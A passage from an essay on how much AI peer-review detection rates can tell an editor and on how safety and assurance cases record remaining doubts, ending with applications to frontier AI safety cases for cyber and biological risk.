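Hullman's example shows that a check can help answer one question but not another. In a model fitted to psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped identify effects that were large relative to the noise, but it did not improve decisions about whether the reported direction of the effect was right.

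This is a strong argument against reading a pass rate as the probability that a conclusion is true, but it doesn't rule out using the check as evidence. An editor who knows how often sound and unsound papers each pass can calculate how strongly a pass supports a paper's conclusion, at least until researchers adapt to the check.

There is a good practical case for AI review, and Hullman does not want to ban it. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), Hullman mentions a journal that used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. Litvak's best system cost about $0.30 per paper. AI reviewers can also do tedious work that people skip. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's code, which would take too much time to do regularly. An AI reviewer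 that catches only a modest share of faults in the code may still do far better than a human reviewer who never looks at it.

### Which detection rates an editor can use

The published rates differ so much that an editor cannot choose one without knowing what kind of fault it describes:

| Faults | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in AI papers (Zhang and colleagues) | EquiReview-R | 95.8% |
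| Planted numerical errors in astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Claude Code | 91.1% |
| Planted errors in psychology (Litvak) | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Planted citation errors in astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Skepthical | 46.7% |
| Strong criticisms by human reviewers (Kim and colleagues) | One AI reviewer, on average | 36.3% |
| Planted faults of reasoning in AI papers (*ProReviewer*) | ProReviewer | 27% |

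If an editor starts with a 50% probability that no such fault exists, and the reviewer recognises every sound objection it raises, a failed search raises that probability to 96% with the highest of these rates but only to 58% with the lowest. The rates for numerical errors are the most usable, because such errors are easy to define and a program can often check them. The rate for human criticisms comes from real reviews, but it measures how well the reviewer agrees with what people happened to notice. Those criticisms would have improved the papers, but many would not have overturned a conclusion.

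Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which planted contradictions in papers, warns that unnatural wording could make them easier to detect, although the reviewers it tested still did poorly. An edit to a sound paper also often conflicts with another part of the text. Natural flaws often create no such conflict, because the authors made the same mistake throughout. But some planted errors are tiny, such as a change in the second decimal place, and may be harder to notice than a natural flaw that overturns a conclusion.

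The mix of faults also matters. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If omissions are common, 71% is too optimistic. Dycke and Gurevych expect their faults to differ from natural ones and warn that a reviewer that passes their test may still do badly on real papers.

Retracted papers can be used to test whether AI evaluators find naturally occurring errors, because the errors are already known. According to Dycke and Gurevych, an earlier study of this kind found that GPT-4o-mini detected around 40% of the errors. Some of these errors, such as plagiarised figures, cannot be found from the paper alone. Such tests also include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and the hardest ones to find may still be in papers that nobody has retracted.

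For the tutoring study, an editor could get a more relevant rate by collecting education papers that explain how the researchers chose their pupils, deleting that explanation from each one, and counting how often the AI reviewer asks for it. If the reviewer asked for it in 90 out of 100 papers but didn't ask in another paper, that would be fairly good evidence that the other paper includes the explanation. The test would not measure how often the reviewer raises objections that nobody thought to test for.

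## How safety cases record the doubts that remain

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors also worry about problems nobody thought to test for. They often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (An assurance case can also cover other properties, such as security.) A safety case can show what a bounded search covered and which doubts are still open, though it cannot make the search complete.

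### How a bounded search becomes a documented claim

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a father deciding whether his teenage son may ride to a football game with a student called Tim. The top claim in the case is that Tim is a safe driver. Narrower claims support it, such as that Tim has had no accidents, and evidence such as testimonials supports those. The father can challenge particular parts of the case. For example, a testimonial might mention a minor accident missing from the official record, or he might notice that nothing in the case covers the condition of Tim's car.

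The car is easier to overlook, because the father has to think of something that isn't there. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of writing safety cases that helps to expose such omissions. Whenever a case breaks a claim into parts, the method requires a side-claim that the parts are enough. If engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard, the side-claim is that they have identified every hazard. This states the closure assumption as a separate claim, which someone then has to defend.

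According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a safety case might defend the completeness of its hazard list with evidence that the engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. A bounded search therefore serves as evidence that the list is complete. This is better than leaving the assumption unstated, because a reviewer can ask what the method tends to miss.

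Testing cannot replace the argument in a safety case, because testing alone would take too long. Critical failures in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and its engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. But if the engineers start out 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. The safety case has to justify that 95% prior probability.

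### What "indefeasible" means

Assurance 2.0 requires a case to be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. This means the developers must have dealt with every doubt they identified and be sure that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives the example of Alice, who tells the time from a clock without considering that it might be faulty. Her belief may be true, but it is not indefeasible, because she should have looked for evidence about the clock.

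Developers therefore have to search for defeaters systematically and record what they find, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. One method is to ask whether each piece of evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. Suppose developers report that a system passed 1,000 tests. An unreliable system will also pass 1,000 tests eventually if failures don't count. The developers should instead claim, if they can, that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and that nobody observed any other failures.

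Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a second team to write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. The second team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. However, finding defeaters has received less attention than recording them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains in detail how to represent and assess defeaters, but leaves methods of finding them to a separate document.

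### What happens to a doubt

Any reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, and the doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. A suspicion is therefore enough to keep the case open, whereas in Dung's argument graphs only an argument can attack a conclusion.

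Someone then has to investigate the doubt. If it is mistaken, the original argument stands. Otherwise, the developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. Either way, they can keep the investigation on record so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how they dealt with it.

In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, with the side-claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that all three might work today but fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no evidence yet about how long the switch and wiring will last. The objection is still open, so the top claim that the light is OK is unsupported.

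The remedy is to replace "the light is OK" with a more exact claim, that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. An objection can therefore improve a claim as well as defeat it. Similarly, the tutoring study might claim only that its programme raises scores on tests that resemble its own exercises.

### Which doubts may stay

A residual doubt is acceptable only if the risk it poses is low. Developers have to consider how likely they are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside and what the worst consequences would be. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

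| Class | Risk | May it stay in the finished case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt is above the acceptable threshold | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | Yes |
| Negligible | Many doubts of the same kind stay below the threshold even together | Yes |

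For example, a program that checks software for errors may leave some questions for a person to settle, and that person might make a mistake. Ten such questions might be acceptable, but not 100. Suppose each has an independent 0.05% chance of hiding a critical flaw, and the acceptable chance of at least one critical flaw is at most 1%. That chance is about 0.5% with ten questions and 4.9% with 100.

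In the tutoring study, the possibility that someone mistyped a few scores could be a negligible doubt. But keener pupils may have volunteered for the programme, and that doubt is not negligible because it might explain the whole result.

Classifying each doubt correctly matters because the logical assessment of a safety case leaves out any doubt the developers have accepted as residual. A serious doubt misclassified as residual therefore does not affect the verdict. Reviewers can still challenge the classification because it stays in the record, but they can't do this for a doubt that nobody thought of.

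### Whether a finite search can meet the standard

Indefeasibility seems impossible to achieve if taken literally. Bloomfield and Rushby write that it is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about", and there may always be such doubts after a bounded search for objections to a complex system.

Proponents of the indefeasibility standard say it does not require certainty. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, says that full knowledge would require omniscience and that people can achieve at most well-justified belief. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* first describes the standard as being sure that no new evidence would change the belief, then adds "more realistically, we cannot imagine any". Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that people may not be fully confident in an indefeasible claim, for instance because it depends on a hazard analysis,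 which nobody can declare perfect.

A finite search can meet this weaker standard, which is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop. But the less imagination people have, the more easily they can meet a standard of "we cannot imagine any". The person who told Deanna Kuhn "I seem to have covered everything" would have met it. How demanding the standard is depends on the people or systems that apply it, so a reader needs evidence of how good they are at finding defeaters.

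The word "indefeasible" is also easy to misunderstand. Here it means that the developers have searched thoroughly and are confident that no credible objection remains, which is closer to what Pollock calls a justified conclusion than to a warranted one. Most readers would take it to mean that no objection could ever succeed.

### Counting the defeaters eliminated

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, which starts from the reasons a claim might be false. To argue that a system is safe, engineers list the ways it could be unsafe and try to rule out each one. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason to think it false.

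The method uses Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters. It also uses defeaters that challenge the evidence itself, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls "undermining" defeaters.

Arguing this way may help people who look too hard for confirmation, but it still needs the closure assumption.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein report confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. Suppose one team identifies ten defeaters to a safety claim and eliminates nine, while another identifies five defeaters to the same claim and eliminates them all. As percentages, the scores are 90% and 100%, so the second team appears to have the stronger case.

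But the first team may have searched better. If there are 12 defeaters in total, the first team has three left to deal with and knows about one of them, while the second team has seven left and doesn't know about any. The first team could also have scored 100% if it had stopped looking before it found the tenth.

The score also depends on how a team divides up its defeaters. A team that has eliminated five out of six could split one of the five into three and report seven out of eight. This would raise the score from 83% to 88%, although the team had learned nothing new.

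Defenders of the method reply that the score is a pair of counts, not a fraction. A team that scores nine out of ten has considered ten defeaters and has one still open, while a team that scores five out of five has considered only five. If the first team eliminates its last defeater, its ten out of ten will be a better result than five out of five. Defenders can also say that finding an unanswered defeater should lower confidence, because people were too confident before they found it.

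This is a good answer to the complaint about percentages. The first team should not accept the safety claim while a serious defeater is open, however well it has searched. But a pair of counts still doesn't show how many defeaters the team missed, or how serious the eliminated ones were. Eliminating ten trivial defeaters could produce the same score as eliminating ten that would each have caused a crash.

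### Applying the method to frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) is unable to help people carry out serious cyberattacks. The top claim, that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", depends on two narrower claims. The first is that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which is especially hard to support with a finite search because nobody can list the attacks that have yet to be invented.

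Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers from both inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the case. The company then has to decide which of the resulting defeaters to investigate first. For each one, it considers:

- how much the defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim
- whether it could break the logic of the argument
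- how likely it is to prove correct
- how much work it would take to resolve.

A company might therefore start with a likely and damaging defeater that takes a day to check, and postpone an unlikely one that takes a month. This is efficient, but a poor estimate could leave an important defeater at the bottom of the list.

Barrett and colleagues propose producing such probabilities by using language models in place of the experts in a Delphi study, a procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates. Repeating the procedure and inspecting the reasoning is easier with models than with human experts. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, particularly if the models all overlook the same considerations.

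Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confidence in the parts of a case affects confidence in the whole. In a small fragment with seven components, 95% confidence in the top claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 95%, and so does subtracting seven doubts of 0.7% from 100%. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. They suspect such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially in judgements about the future.

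Bloomfield and Rushby, who described both calculations, no longer recommend them for general use. In a note added to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* in August 2025, they say that newer methods are much more precise because they account for how the parts of an argument support its conclusion. With the old calculations, a developer could also raise the calculated confidence just by deleting a doubtful part of the argument, even though the deletion would leave a gap in the logic.

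The newer method, in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), accounts for how independent and diverse the supporting claims are. Suppose a claim has two independent arguments, each with a 90% chance of being sound. The claim has an 81% chance of adequate support if it needs both arguments, and a 99% chance if either is enough. The 99.3% figure is therefore a warning about long chains of necessary claims. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim might need less confidence in each.

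### Doubts about the decision-maker's own understanding

A safety case may record every known doubt and still mislead an executive who doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a short case that they understand enough to decide. This second case includes a register of what they don't understand and whether each gap matters to the decision. Gaps that don't matter can stay open.

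The paper also treats a feeling of unease as a way to discover defeaters. For example, an executive who feels uneasy about a list of hazards could record this before being able to say what is missing. This would be useful when AI has written much of the safety case, since the text may seem coherent even if nobody understands it. The paper tries the method on two scenarios, one of them a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It also devises tests of whether a decision-maker understands enough, but does not yet try them, so it is unclear how well people can recognise which gaps in their own understanding matter.

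### A verdict about biological weapons

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion. The doubt is about how much warning the tests can give about later models. If models improve gradually, a developer may see several approach the threshold before one crosses it. But if the next model improves suddenly, there may be no near misses, and a reassuring result for Mythos 5.2 would be weak evidence about its successor.

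How serious the doubt is therefore depends on the claim. If the tests measured Mythos 5.2's abilities well, the doubt matters little to a claim that this model is below the threshold. It matters much more to a claim that the tests will give enough warning before any future model crosses the threshold. An error in that claim could contribute to a biological attack, so even a small chance of error might count as significant under Assurance 2.0. If so, the developer could not accept the doubt as residual. It would have to find a better way to detect sudden improvements or stop claiming that its tests will give enough warning.
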